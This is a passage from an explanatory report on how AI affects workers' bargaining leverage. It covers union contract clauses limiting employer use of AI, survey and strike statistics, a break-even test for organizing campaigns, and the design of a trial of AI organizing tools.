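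Licensed and physical jobs are safer, but a licence protects only the tasks that the law reserves for people who hold it. In December 2026, Hughes (2026) reported that a hospital in the Bronx, New York, had laid off 12 nurses to replace them with outsourced AI. Many nurses work away from the bedside, reviewing records or dealing with insurers, and this work is easier to automate. A hospital could therefore cut some nursing jobs while still depending completely on the nurses on its wards.

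Electricians and other building workers gain more directly from AI, because companies urgently want data centres and can't build them with software. The building boom also improves the workers' fallback. If an electrician produces $100 an hour, could earn $60 at another site, and can't be replaced, her wage under the formula is $80 an hour instead of $65. This advantage will last only as long as the boom. Many large US construction projects have agreements that forbid strikes until the work is finished, so unions have to use most of their leverage before construction starts.

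In theory, staff who build and run AI systems should also do well. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, the workers who gain are those employers need both to build AI and to use it. If a system earns $200 an hour and stops without the engineer who runs it, the formula gives her $115 an hour. If the system could earn $120 an hour without her, her wage would fall to $55.

That second case is now plausible. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* describes technology workers starting to respond by forming and joining unions. Smith (2026), in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, urges them to organize around more than labour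 law and workplace complaints. Few have a union contract yet, so they may have to build a union while their leverage is shrinking.

Some workers may lose leverage without any event that would prompt a strike. Deminne (2026) reports in *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* that a union of nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University says AI is shrinking its workforce without mass layoffs, which the union calls "passive automation". The union has an interest in making that case, but the mechanism is plausible. If ten clerks retire and the university replaces only six, nobody has lost a job. After a few years of this, the university would be bargaining with fewer clerks and would be more used to operating without them.

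## Contract terms that limit how employers use AI

A union that expects its members to become easier to replace can bargain for job protections while they are still hard to replace. The clerical workers at Yale, for example, could ask for a minimum number of clerks in each department, so that the university would have to hire when people retired. They might accept a smaller raise in return, since the minimum would still apply after their threat to strike had weakened.

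The bargaining formula can be used to estimate roughly what such a rule is worth. In the earlier example, AI that could do part of a striker's work cut her wage from $65 to $45 an hour. A clause barring this use of AI would keep her wage close to $65. If both sides think there is an even chance that AI will be able to do the work by the next contract, the clause is worth about $10 an hour to her from then on, and costs the employer the same. An employer that expects AI to improve quickly will want a lot in exchange for the clause, while one that doubts it may agree to the clause for little in return.

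Under Hollywood actors' 2026 tentative agreement, producers may not use an actor's digital replica (a computer-generated copy of their face, body or voice) during a strike if that use needs the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Most US strikes begin after an agreement has expired, so a union also needs wording that keeps such a rule in force after that. After expiry, US employers usually have to leave pay and conditions unchanged until talks reach a deadlock, but their duty to arbitrate mostly ends with the agreement.

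US unions have another reason to write limits on AI into their contracts. The Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions* points out that labour law doesn't clearly make algorithmic management a mandatory subject of bargaining (one the employer must negotiate over if the union asks). A contract can create that duty for the workers it covers.

### What the clauses require

Under the contract covering journalists at the US news company Politico, management must warn the union 60 days ahead and bargain in good faith before it introduces certain AI tools, Press Gazette reports. The requirement applies to tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). An employer could try to avoid such a clause by describing a new tool as a minor upgrade. Good-faith bargaining also doesn't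 require agreement, so an employer could give notice, hold a few meetings, concede a training session and start using the tool after 60 days. If the contract bars strikes until it expires, the union has little leverage in those meetings.

Contract terms requiring human review of discipline predate modern AI. The Teamsters' national agreement with the delivery company UPS bars dismissals "based solely upon information received from GPS or any successor system", except for dishonesty. A manager who sees a suspicious GPS record can comply by having a supervisor follow the driver the next day, then basing the dismissal on both the record and the supervisor's observations. Hilfr, the Danish cleaning platform, accepted a broader rule in its second agreement with the union 3F. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) reports that Hilfr must take "full responsibility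 for algorithmic decisions", explain them, and let workers contest them through Denmark's labour dispute system. But a platform could explain every decision by saying only "your rating fell below 4.2", which wouldn't tell a cleaner whether the rating was fair.

Contracts often limit the purposes of monitoring but still allow the technology. The actors' 2026 agreement forbids producers to use fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans "for any purpose unrelated to the motion picture", with an exception for security equipment such as door locks. A producer can keep collecting fingerprints as long as it can connect them to the film. In Italy, two unions made a 2018 agreement with Partesa, a Heineken subsidiary, about a phone app that monitors drivers' conduct and emotional states. Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues note in *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European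 Services Sectors* that the agreement's permitted purposes for monitoring include productivity, safety and protecting company property. An employer could justify almost any tracking of a delivery driver by citing one of these purposes.

Other clauses protect jobs. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* says the contract at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, requires AI to "support — not replace — workers". An employer could comply by dismissing nobody but leaving jobs empty when people quit, so a minimum staffing level would protect a union better.

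If jobs disappear, a contract can soften the loss. Belgium's 1983 Collective Agreement No. 39 makes employers consult workers' representatives about new technology, including "potential training or retraining measures", but an employer could consult them and then offer only a short online course. Severance is harder to weaken because it is a sum of money. Under the Culinary Workers Union's 2023 agreements with Las Vegas casinos, workers who lose their jobs to technology get $2,000 for each year worked. A housekeeper with ten years' service would receive $20,000, but a casino that saved $50,000 a year by automating her job would recover the payment in under five months.

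Very few clauses give workers a direct share of the gains from AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won one in its 2025 contract for commercials. Using an actor's digital replica to generate a performance "triggers a 1.5x session fee", plus the usual fees for showing the advertisement. If the ordinary session fee were $800, the actor would get an extra $400, which might not deter an advertiser that saved $50,000 by avoiding a day of filming.

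Most of these clauses give the employer leeway because their wording is broad. In WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026), Birte Dedden of UNI Europa, a federation of service unions, praises new Italian agreements for naming particular technologies, such as chatbots in call centres, and setting rules for each. But a clause about chatbots may not cover whatever replaces them. The UPS contract addresses this with the phrase "or any successor system".

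### What Hollywood won in 2023 and 2026

According to AI Job Watch, the writers' 2023 agreement bars AI from writing or rewriting scripts and bars AI output from counting as source material. Without the second rule, a studio could have used AI to generate a rough story and paid a writer the lower rate for adapting it. Writers may use AI if the company consents. Studios must also disclose whether AI helped develop any material they give to writers, according to Portside.

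The 2026 renewal keeps these protections and adds one about training AI. According to a summary by the Writers Guild of America (WGA), a company must notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates new material. The union can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers, but the company could hold that discussion without paying them anything.

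The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the contract summary "fairly light" on AI. The union had concentrated on its health fund, which should receive at least $321 million more over the contract. WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that its negotiators accepted a four-year term to get that money. About 90 percent of those who voted approved the deal (WGA, 2026). With the four-year term, the writers' next opportunity to strike over a renewal comes in May 2030, when AI may be much better at writing scripts.

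The actors gained more. Their 2023 agreement required informed consent and pay for digital replicas. It also required consent when a producer used an actor's name and features to prompt an AI system for a performer with a recognizable eye, nose, ear or mouth, as SAG-AFTRA explains. The Association of Talent Agents lists these changes, among others:

| Use of AI | 2023 agreement | 2026 agreement |
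| --- | --- | --- |
| Replica made from existing footage, without a scan | No explicit protection | The same protection as a scanned replica |
| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts in July 2027 or later |
| Replica that the producer didn't create | Pay open to negotiation | At least the daily minimum, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them |
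| Synthetic performer who resembles no real person | Notice to the union, then bargaining | Must also bring "significant additional value" to the film |

The actors, much like the writers, got notice and a discussion about AI training. The actors' rule applies only when a producer is paid for licensing performances to an unaffiliated company for a commercial AI system open to the public. A studio that trained its own private model on old films wouldn't have to notify anyone.

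The rule on synthetic performers may prove the most important, but its effect depends on what counts as "significant additional value". The producer has to show that the synthetic performer adds something a replica of a real actor couldn't. It is unclear whether lower cost would count, so an arbitrator may have to decide. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that studios have long resisted fixed rules for technology with no record of use, and the two sides settled on negotiation and arbitration instead.

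The union can also seek damages greater than the fee a human actor would have earned. Suppose a role would pay an actor $50,000, a synthetic performer costs $10,000, and the union proves half of all violations. If damages equalled the actor's fee, breaking the rule would cost a studio $10,000 + 0.5 × $50,000 = $35,000 on average, which is less than hiring the actor. Damages would have to exceed $80,000 before the studio had a financial reason to comply. Members ratified the agreement with 91.4 percent in favour, according to Screen Daily, and it runs until June 2030.

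### How common the clauses are

The largest US collection of contract provisions on workplace technology is *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), from the Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley. Kresge reviewed more than 500 contracts and collected provisions from over 175 of them, or roughly a third. The national share could be quite different, because the inventory is meant to show a variety of approaches and doesn't need a representative sample. Many of the provisions cover technology in general rather than AI. Kresge offers them as information and not as model language, but unions that want text to adapt can use the Digital Bargaining Hub, which is run by a global federation of public-sector unions and listed as a resource in DAIR's *Contract Language*.

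In journalism, NewsGuild had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions by July 2026, its president told Axios.

Eurofound reports that 20 percent of European service unions had an agreement addressing AI and that 42 percent were in talks. Both figures come from the survey by Brunnerová and colleagues, who contacted UNI Europa's member unions between May and September 2023 and heard from 148 representatives in 32 countries. Only 90 answered the question about agreements, so the 20 percent is about 18 unions. Another 69 percent had no such agreement, and 11 percent didn't know. The 42 percent includes discussions that weren't strictly collective bargaining.

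The researchers also read 31 agreements that dealt with AI or algorithmic management and found that most made only general references to technology.

These figures are now three years old. Dedden says a second round of research, in 2025, found many more agreements with AI clauses, particularly in Spain and Italy. She credits a Spanish national framework that she says requires new agreements to address AI or digital technology. In 2023, only 110 of 1,773 agreements in Spain, about 6 percent, regulated the introduction of new technology of any kind, according to official statistics.

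### What union members say about their contracts

A clause may do little for workers who don't know it exists. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports a survey of 1,634 US union members, conducted through the polling company YouGov in January and February 2025. The survey asked whether their contracts contained any of six protections, such as notice of electronic monitoring or a right to correct the data it collects.

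Thirty-eight percent of respondents reported at least one contract clause limiting how employers use AI, about 20 percent said they had none, and 42 percent didn't know. If those who didn't know had such clauses as often as those who did know, the true share would be about 65 percent. Notice was the most common protection, reported by 23 percent. Only 12 percent reported a right to correct data.

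Hertel-Fernandez then compared members who reported a clause with members who didn't. Both groups rated, from one to five, how much they agreed that they understood how tracking tools affected their jobs and that they had meaningful input into how their workplace used technology. Members who reported a clause scored 0.76 points higher on understanding and 1.03 points higher on input. Adjusting for members' demographics, industry and union reduced the gaps to 0.55 and 0.75. The adjusted gap in input, which has a margin of error of about 0.14, is three-quarters of the distance between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree". Each additional protection was associated with another 0.15 points of understanding and 0.21 of input.

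These differences are substantial, but Hertel-Fernandez warns that the clauses may not have caused them. A member who goes to union meetings is more likely to know what is in the contract and also more likely to feel heard at work. The survey measures what members believe, and nobody checked their answers against the contracts. One reason for caution is that members with contracts from 2021 or earlier were more likely to report a protection than those with contracts from 2024 or 2025 (51 percent against 36 percent), although AI was a much more prominent issue by 2024. Some of the older clauses may concern cameras or GPS.

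Members whose contracts required notice or gave them a right to correct data tended to report more understanding and more input. Limits on what data the employer could collect were not related to either. These limits may still protect workers well, since members might never notice that the employer isn't collecting the data.

Unions that had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to have at least one protection, and so were unions that invited members to bargaining sessions. This fits the idea that employers agree to these protections when they believe a strike is possible. It also means a union can't expect to get them just by copying good wording from a database.

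### Politico's AI tools go to arbitration

Oliver Philipp of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, the German foundation that co-sponsored the European research, says even the best AI agreement is "worthless" if management ignores it. Soon after Politico's journalists ratified theirs in 2024, they had to test whether it could be enforced.

The company introduced two AI tools without the required notice or bargaining. Live Summaries produced homepage coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. Capitol AI Report-Builder wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers that cited journalists' articles. No editor reviewed either tool's output, although the contract required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering.

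The journalists' union filed its first grievances in August 2024. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the notice, bargaining and oversight requirements. He found that Live Summaries contained factual errors that Politico never corrected, and that the Report-Builder's reports contained "glaring errors". In his view, AI used this way "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". NewsGuild's *VICTORY* reports that, after months of further talks, Politico agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries. These accounts come from the union's side, but Axios also reports that management dismantled the tools.

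The case shows that an arbitrator will enforce an AI clause, but the ruling came fifteen months after the first grievances, and the Report-Builder apparently stayed available even longer. A clause requiring the employer to suspend a disputed tool until the arbitrator rules would remove most of what the employer gains from delay.

The violation was also unusually easy to detect, because some of the mistakes appeared on the homepage, where every journalist could read them. Workers scheduled by a faulty program may never learn why they got fewer hours. The arbitrator's "yet" also leaves open what happens when the tools improve. The union could still win if an employer gave no notice, but an employer that gave notice, bargained and had an editor skim the output might satisfy the whole clause.

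A rule about new tools also doesn't stop a company from employing fewer journalists. NewsGuild put the unit's size at over 270 when it announced the ruling and over 225 when it announced the shutdown. It doesn't explain the difference, which may have nothing to do with AI.

### Proposals to widen bargaining rights

Clauses like these can't help the large majority of US workers who have no union. In computer occupations, where AI is changing jobs quickly, unions represent only 4.4 percent of workers, according to Axios. Hertel-Fernandez also found that the industries where workers reported the most monitoring, such as retail and warehousing, weren't the ones where union members reported the most protection.

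The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026 with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups, argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs but need more power to act on it. It calls on Congress to pass the PRO Act, which would, among other things, stop employers from permanently replacing strikers. The Economic Policy Institute's earlier report, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, also backed the Public Service Freedom to Negotiate Act, which would guarantee bargaining rights to state and local government employees, and suggested clarifying workers' right to bargain about AI. Clarifying that right is the smallest of these changes, but it would help every existing union whose employer refuses to discuss a new system.

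The institute also suggests sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers a whole industry, or boards on which workers, employers and the government set industry standards together. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* and the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* made similar proposals in October and November 2026. An industry-wide rule would stop a company from undercutting a rival that had agreed to limits on AI. But a board can't monitor each workplace, and a workplace with no steward would have nobody to file a grievance like the one Politico's journalists filed.

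### Do the clauses slow adoption and cost jobs?

Employers object that limits on AI delay its benefits, including some for workers. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, says AI can help prevent violence at work and help managers coach employees, Portside reports. A company that has to negotiate over every tool may also lose customers to one that doesn't, and so need fewer workers. In Leduc and Liu's model of automation and wages, employers with the option to automate create more jobs, so a ban could mean fewer openings.

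Defenders of the clauses reply that some delay is useful. Politico might have avoided publishing errors under its own name if it had given its journalists 60 days to test the tools. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that bargaining puts "productive constraints" on employers, which push them to invest in workers' skills and compete on quality. It uses Deutsche Telekom as a case study, but one large German company with unusually strong worker representation can show only that this approach is possible, not that most firms would do as well.

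No published study seems to have measured whether firms with AI clauses adopt the technology more slowly or employ fewer people. The cost to employers must depend heavily on the clause, though. If a tool would save a company $600,000 a year for three years, a 60-day delay would cost it about $99,000, or 5.5 percent of the three-year savings. A ban would cost it the full $1.8 million and give it much more reason to move the work to a non-union site.

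## Does cheaper organizing make up for lost leverage?

Contract limits on AI protect only workers who already have a union. For workers still trying to form one, AI can make the campaign cheaper but also reduce the raise they would win. They come out ahead only if the campaign improves enough to make up for the smaller raise.

### A break-even test

A worker's expected gain from a campaign is

chance of success × raise − cost of the campaign.

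Success here means a signed contract, since an election win alone doesn't raise anyone's pay. The gain is the difference between a worker's pay under the contract and what she would earn without it, so preventing a $5 cut counts as much as winning a $5 raise. The drawbacks for her include the time she spends, the risk of dismissal and any pay she loses in a strike.

All the numbers in this test are illustrations. In the earlier bargaining example, the pay of a worker who could get $30 an hour elsewhere fell from $65 to $45, and then to $35, as AI let the employer earn more without her. Her raise over $30 is therefore $35, $15 or $5 an hour. Suppose her campaign has a 30 percent chance of success and costs her the equivalent of $3 an hour. With the $35 raise, her expected gain is

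0.3 × $35 − $3 = $7.50 an hour.

If AI cuts the raise to $15, the chance of success has to reach 70 percent to keep the expected gain before costs at $10.50. If the raise falls to $5, even a certain win would fall short of that amount.

A cheaper campaign lowers the bar. If AI tools cut the cost from $3 to $1, she breaks even at a chance of about 57 percent. The general formula is

break-even chance = (old chance × old raise − old cost + new cost) / new raise.

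Cheaper organizing makes up for only a third of the loss. If the chance of winning stays at 30 percent, the smaller raise lowers her expected gain by $6, and the cheaper campaign gives back $2. The other $4 has to come from winning more often, but a better chance of winning is also worth less than before. Ten more percentage points used to be worth $3.50 an hour to her and are now worth $1.50.

A union should still use AI tools even if they don't fully make up for its members' lost leverage, because employers will adopt AI whatever the union does. If a campaign seeks a $5 raise, running it at the old cost would leave a worker $1.50 worse off on average. Running it more cheaply with the tools would leave her 50 cents better off, though still much worse off than before AI.

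Unions already win most elections, so most of the improvement has to come from getting more campaigns to a vote and signing more contracts after wins. Suppose 45 percent of campaigns reach a vote, unions win 80 percent of those elections, and 83 percent of the wins lead to a contract. Overall, about 30 percent of campaigns then end in a contract. Winning every election would raise that to only 37 percent. If unions still won 80 percent of elections but got 75 percent of campaigns to a vote and contracts after 95 percent of wins, it would rise to 57 percent.

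Cheaper campaigns may also become more common. If a campaign has a 30 percent chance of winning a $15 raise and costs each worker $1, each worker gains $3.50 on average. A little more than twice as many workers would then have to take part for their total gain to match the old total. The extra campaigns would help workers who would otherwise never have had one, but those who would have organized anyway would still be worse off.

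### Four groups of workers

The table applies the test to four groups, using guesses about how AI will change each number. Domestic workers start from smaller amounts because each bargains with one household at a time.

| Group | Raise per hour | Chance of success | Cost per hour | Expected gain per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call-centre staff | $35 → $5 | 30% → 45% | $3 → $1 | $7.50 → $1.25 |
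| Hospital nurses | $35 → $32 | 30% → 35% | $3 → $2 | $7.50 → $9.20 |
| Warehouse workers | $35 → $25 | 30% → 30% | $3 → $3 | $7.50 → $4.50 |
| Domestic workers | $4 → $4 | 10% → 20% | $0.50 → $0.25 | −$0.10 → $0.55 |

For call-centre staff, AI mainly reduces the raise a union could win, because it can do their main task. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that the software company Salesforce cut 4,000 customer support jobs as it moved to AI agents. In the closest case involving a union, staff at the eating disorders helpline won their election but lost their jobs before they could bargain. Neither case shows what a call-centre union could still win in pay, so the $5 is a guess. At a 45 percent chance of success, the raise would have to stay at about $19 for these workers to break even.

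Workers might lose less leverage if AI changes their jobs more than it replaces them. Ben Begleiter of the hospitality union UNITE HERE told Nonprofit Quarterly that this is what his union has seen so far, "at least in hospitality". UNITE HERE has also negotiated severance pay and longer protection for laid-off workers, which may be worth more than a raise to someone whose job could disappear within two years.

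Nurses keep most of their leverage, and the evidence for this is better than for the other groups. Strikes and lockouts fell by nearly 16 percent across the US in 2025 but rose by 58.3 percent in health care and social assistance, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *In a cooling strike climate, healthcare heated up* (2026). The number of workers involved in that sector's strikes and lockouts rose by 151.9 percent. The Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* (2026) describes how 5,000 nurses at Providence hospitals in Oregon struck for 46 days and won substantial raises, better staffing plans and guaranteed pay for missed breaks and meals.

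Those strikes show that hospitals still depend on nurses, but not that AI tools helped the nurses organize. Nurses' unions also expect threats to their leverage. At the AFL-CIO's 2026 convention, the president of National Nurses United accused billionaires of having "every interest in de-skilling and replacing us", according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. If software made some of the judgements nurses make now, a hospital could give part of their work to less qualified staff where the law allows it. That would reduce the nurses' raise even if software provided no hands-on care.

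In warehouses, AI affects all three numbers, often to the workers' disadvantage. Unions can use it to clean up their lists, but employers can use it to look for organizers, and large employers already spend heavily on resisting unions. The table assumes that these effects cancel out. If monitoring instead cut the chance of success to 20 percent, the expected gain would fall from $4.50 to $2. The raise depends on how much work robots can do and how easily a company can reroute orders during a strike. There is good evidence that some warehouse employers monitor organizing, but hardly any on how much this changes the chance of success. Membership figures don't help much either, because the 13.6 percent rate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026) covers all of transportation and warehousing, including airlines and railways.

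AI doesn't directly reduce domestic workers' leverage, because a family can't use a chatbot to clean the bathroom or lift a grandparent out of bed. It could improve their chance of getting a raise and make asking easier, but the only figures come from Ask Aya's small test, which had no comparison group. Success also means less for them, since it is a raise from one household and not a contract. AI could still reduce their leverage indirectly. If office workers lose their jobs to AI, some may look for cleaning or care work, and others may stop paying a cleaner.

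### When employers use AI too

The test treats the chance, the raise and the cost as independent, but they affect each other. In the earlier warehouse example, a smaller raise kept a worker out of the campaign even after AI tools had saved her time. So if the raise fell from $35 to $15, the 30 percent chance would probably fall too. But a union that gets more people involved may win a larger share of whatever there is to bargain over.

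Employers can also respond with their own tools. Suppose a union has reached a 57 percent chance of winning at a cost of $1, which is just enough to break even with a $15 raise. If the employer's software then lowers the chance to 47 percent and raises the cost to $2, the expected gain falls from $7.50 to about $5.

Many employers are less prepared than this implies. The law firm Littler surveyed 665 in-house lawyers, human resources staff and executives, nearly all at companies with US headquarters. Carolino (2026), in *Less than a fifth of US employers proactively talk to workers fearing*, reports that 9 percent called their organizations "very prepared" for labour problems caused by AI. Of the unionized organizations with a labour relations strategy, 37 percent had a plan for operating through a strike. The article also gives a figure of "43", without a unit, for unionized organizations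 that had used AI in bargaining. If this is a percentage, like the figures around it, a union may well face an employer that has used AI to prepare.

### Does easy participation mean weak commitment?

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that a protest organized online may be weaker than an equally large one from an earlier period. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington needed months to arrange transport, food and sound equipment. That work taught them to make decisions together and showed politicians that the movement could do other difficult things. Social media lets a movement fill a square within days, but the movement may then have no way to agree on its next move, and politicians have less reason to fear it.

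The same thing could happen with union cards. Suppose 50 of the 100 workers at a site would go on strike (these numbers are invented too). If signing a card means coming to a meeting, perhaps 45 of those 50 sign, along with five of the others. If everyone gets a link and three automatic reminders, perhaps 48 of the 50 sign, along with 30 of the others. The union now has 78 cards instead of 50, but only three of the extra 28 come from workers who would strike. Organizers usually want cards from 70 percent of workers before they go public. With 50 cards, they would have known to keep talking to people, but with 78 they have passed that threshold.

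The political scientists Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg are more optimistic about loose ties. In *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012), they argue that people don't always need a strong organization or a shared identity to act together. Someone who posts her own story under a common slogan is expressing herself, so she has a reason to take part even if nobody makes her. Her post can also draw in people who see it. Spain's 2011 protests against austerity spread this way, largely without the unions and parties that would once have led them.

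Which account applies depends on what a campaign needs from people. A thousand loosely connected supporters can embarrass a coffee chain or spread news of an election win to other shops, but a strike requires the same people to give up their pay week after week and trust that their colleagues are doing the same. Campaigns can also combine loose and close ties. In 2018, West Virginia teachers used a large Facebook group to spread their anger across the state, but they also talked and voted in their own schools before walking out.

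A union can let AI handle the reminders but still require one step that takes some effort or courage. For example, it could count a card as firm support only once the worker has also worn a union badge for a shift. This is a fairly cheap way to avoid mistaking more cards for a higher chance of success, though it slows the campaign and so gives up some of the savings in the break-even test.

### Fear of AI as a reason to organize

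AI might increase support for unions even if no union uses it, because workers are afraid of losing their jobs. In a survey by Littler, which sells advice on this problem, 87 percent of respondents thought unions would use fears about AI to spur organizing in the coming year, Carolino reports. Fifty-eight percent said job losses had come up in union discussions or bargaining, but only 17 percent described their communication with worried employees as proactive and consistent. These answers come from managers and lawyers, so they are evidence of what employers fear.

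Workers trust unions more than employers or either political party to protect them from harm by AI, according to AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, which Ryan (2026) covered in May in *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says*. Political independents favored unions over the Democrats by more than four to one and over the Republicans by more than five to one. Only 7 percent of employed respondents said their employer had disclosed how or when it used AI to monitor them. The AFL-CIO, a union federation, commissioned the poll. Trusting unions is also much easier than joining one. According to Fisher Phillips' *Unions Reach Decades-High Approval Rating* (2026), 77 percent of adults aged 18 to 34 approve of unions, but only 7.2 percent of workers aged 16 to 34 belong to one.

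Workers also have to believe they can win, especially if each is waiting for the others to act first. In Gallup's August 2026 poll, a record 47 percent wanted unions to have more influence, but only 27 percent expected unions to become stronger, down from 34 percent in 2023. Among union members, 45 percent expected unions to weaken and 33 percent expected them to become stronger.

Federal employees' response to a threat may indicate how other workers would respond. In 2025 the Trump administration took bargaining rights away from more than a million federal employees. The share represented by a union still rose from 29.9 to 31.1 percent, the largest one-year increase since 2011, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Union membership rose in 2025*. Some workers probably joined a union for protection. But many people left the federal government that year, and if they were less likely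 to have union representation than those who stayed, the share would have risen even without new members.

Fear of dismissal can also keep workers from organizing. In the warehouse example, dismissal cost a worker $10,000. If AI made new jobs harder to find and doubled that amount, a 5 percent risk of dismissal would cost her $1,000 on average instead of $500. She might then be less willing to help start a union, even if she wanted one more.

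### Elections, membership and strikes since 2022

If AI tools had already made organizing much easier, unions might be winning more elections, gaining members and striking more. Some of these numbers rose in the latest full year and others fell. The table uses figures from the Center for American Progress, the employer-side law firm Ogletree Deakins and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, along with two strike counts.

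| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Union elections | 2,124 | 1,498 |
| Union wins in elections that workers or unions requested (fiscal years) | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| Union members | 14.3 million | 14.7 million |
| Strikes and lockouts of every size | 359 | 303 |
| Workers in stoppages of 1,000 or more people | 271,500 | 306,800 |

The earlier rise in organizing began before modern AI tools such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. By late May of that year, workers, unions and employers had filed more election petitions than in the whole previous fiscal year, according to *First Three Quarters' Union Election Petitions Up 56%*, a National Labor Relations Board press release that the Board later corrected.

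Union election petitions rose from 2,593 in fiscal year 2023 to 3,286 in 2024, according to National Law Review's *Union Election Petitions Up 27%; Labor Board Activity Highest in a Decade* (2024). Changes in the law explain much of the increase. After the Cemex decision of August 2023, employers that wanted an election often had to request one themselves. Ogletree Deakins counts 489 employer petitions in 2024, while the highest number in any year from 2016 to 2023 was 62. Employers therefore filed at least 427 of the 693 additional petitions. Proskauer's *On the Rise* also credits more aggressive organizing and new rules that sped up elections.

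The fall in 2025 has explanations that don't involve AI either. President Trump dismissed a member of the Labor Board in January, which left it unable to decide cases for 345 days. A government shutdown then stopped elections for six weeks, though the Center for American Progress notes they were already 20 percent below the previous year's pace. Bloomberg Government's *Unionizing Set to Fall Due to Economic, Political Headwinds* (2026) also points to a volatile economy. Petitions have stayed low in 2026, and Fisher Phillips expects the year to finish about 22 percent below the 2024 peak.

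LRI (2026), a consultancy that works for employers, counted 479 petitions in the first quarter of 2026, down from 538 a year earlier, but the rate at which petitions led to elections rose from 68.8 to 78.1 percent. This looks a little like what better tools would produce, since unions that mapped workplaces more accurately would drop weak campaigns sooner and take more of the rest to a vote. But unions that had become more cautious under a hostile Board would do the same, and LRI warns against reading too much into three months.

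Union membership grew by about 410,000 in 2025, but new elections can explain only a small part of this. Bloomberg Government counts 65,542 workers newly organized through Labor Board elections that year, about a sixth of the increase even if all of them joined. Apart from errors in the membership survey, which missed October, most of the rest must come from hiring by employers that already had unions, public-sector organizing and voluntary recognition.

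Strike figures depend on what researchers count. Jacobin's *Strikes Are Down, but Workers Are Rediscovering Their Power* (2026), by researchers who try to record every US strike, describes a rise in 2022 and 2023, a sharp drop in 2024 and a quiet 2025. The Economic Policy Institute, using federal data on large stoppages, reports that more workers went on strike in 2025. Both are right, because there were fewer strikes but some were big. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026) reports 30 large stoppages that year, well above the 20-year average of 17.8.

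A single campaign can also change the yearly total of strikes and lockouts. The total fell from 471 in 2023 to 359 in 2024, largely because Starbucks workers held fewer one-day strikes (Pittsburgh Union Progress, *Labor Action Tracker report shares some striking facts about 2024*, 2025). In 2018, without the help of language models, 485,200 workers took part in large stoppages, more than in any year since.

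A real effect from AI tools probably wouldn't show up in national totals. If unions had used the tools in 5 percent of the 2,124 elections in 2024, and the tools had raised the win rate by ten points, unions would have won about 11 more elections, while the total number of elections changed by 626 the following year. For the same reason, the recent fall in elections doesn't show that employers' AI is working. No public record lists which union or employer campaigns used AI.

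### What a convincing study would look like

A large union, or a network such as EWOC that hears from many new groups of workers, could run a randomized trial. It would pair campaigns of similar size in similar industries, then randomly choose which one in each pair gets the AI tools. The other should get extra staff time or money of equal value to the tools, because otherwise the study might only show that campaigns do better with more help.

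A trial of AI organizing tools would have to randomly assign whole campaigns to use them or go without, because organizers on the same campaign share their notes. At a coffee chain with hundreds of shops, it would have to assign whole regions, because baristas in neighbouring shops talk to each other.

The researchers should count every campaign from its first serious conversation, because counting only elections would miss the campaigns that fell apart early, where better tools might help most. The main outcomes would be recognition, a signed first contract, and pay compared with that of similar non-union workers. First contracts take 463 days on average, so the researchers would have to follow each campaign for about three years. They should also record dismissals and the number of jobs, because a raise is worth less if the employer then automates half the jobs.

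A small trial of this kind would be practical and could show whether the tools have an effect as large as the break-even test requires, but it could easily miss a modest one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 30 to 57 percent, researchers would need roughly 50 campaigns in each group. Detecting a rise to 40 percent would take about 350 in each group. The total of 700 is nearly half the number of union elections in the country in 2025.

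Organizers may not like withholding a useful tool from half of their campaigns. They could instead give it to every campaign eventually and draw lots for the order, although each campaign can serve as a comparison only until it gets the tool. The union should keep the list of campaigns secret until the campaigns end, so that employers can't check whether they are on it. An AI company shouldn't control the results, even if it provides the software for free.

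The trial would measure how AI tools affect cost and the chance of success. It couldn't measure how much leverage workers lose, because unions can't randomly assign which employers adopt AI. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare first contracts in jobs that AI can largely do with those in jobs it can't, before and after employers began using it, while allowing for other changes in those industries. Without that estimate, researchers could find that AI tools had raised the chance of success from 30 to 57 percent and still not know whether the gain made up for the lost leverage.
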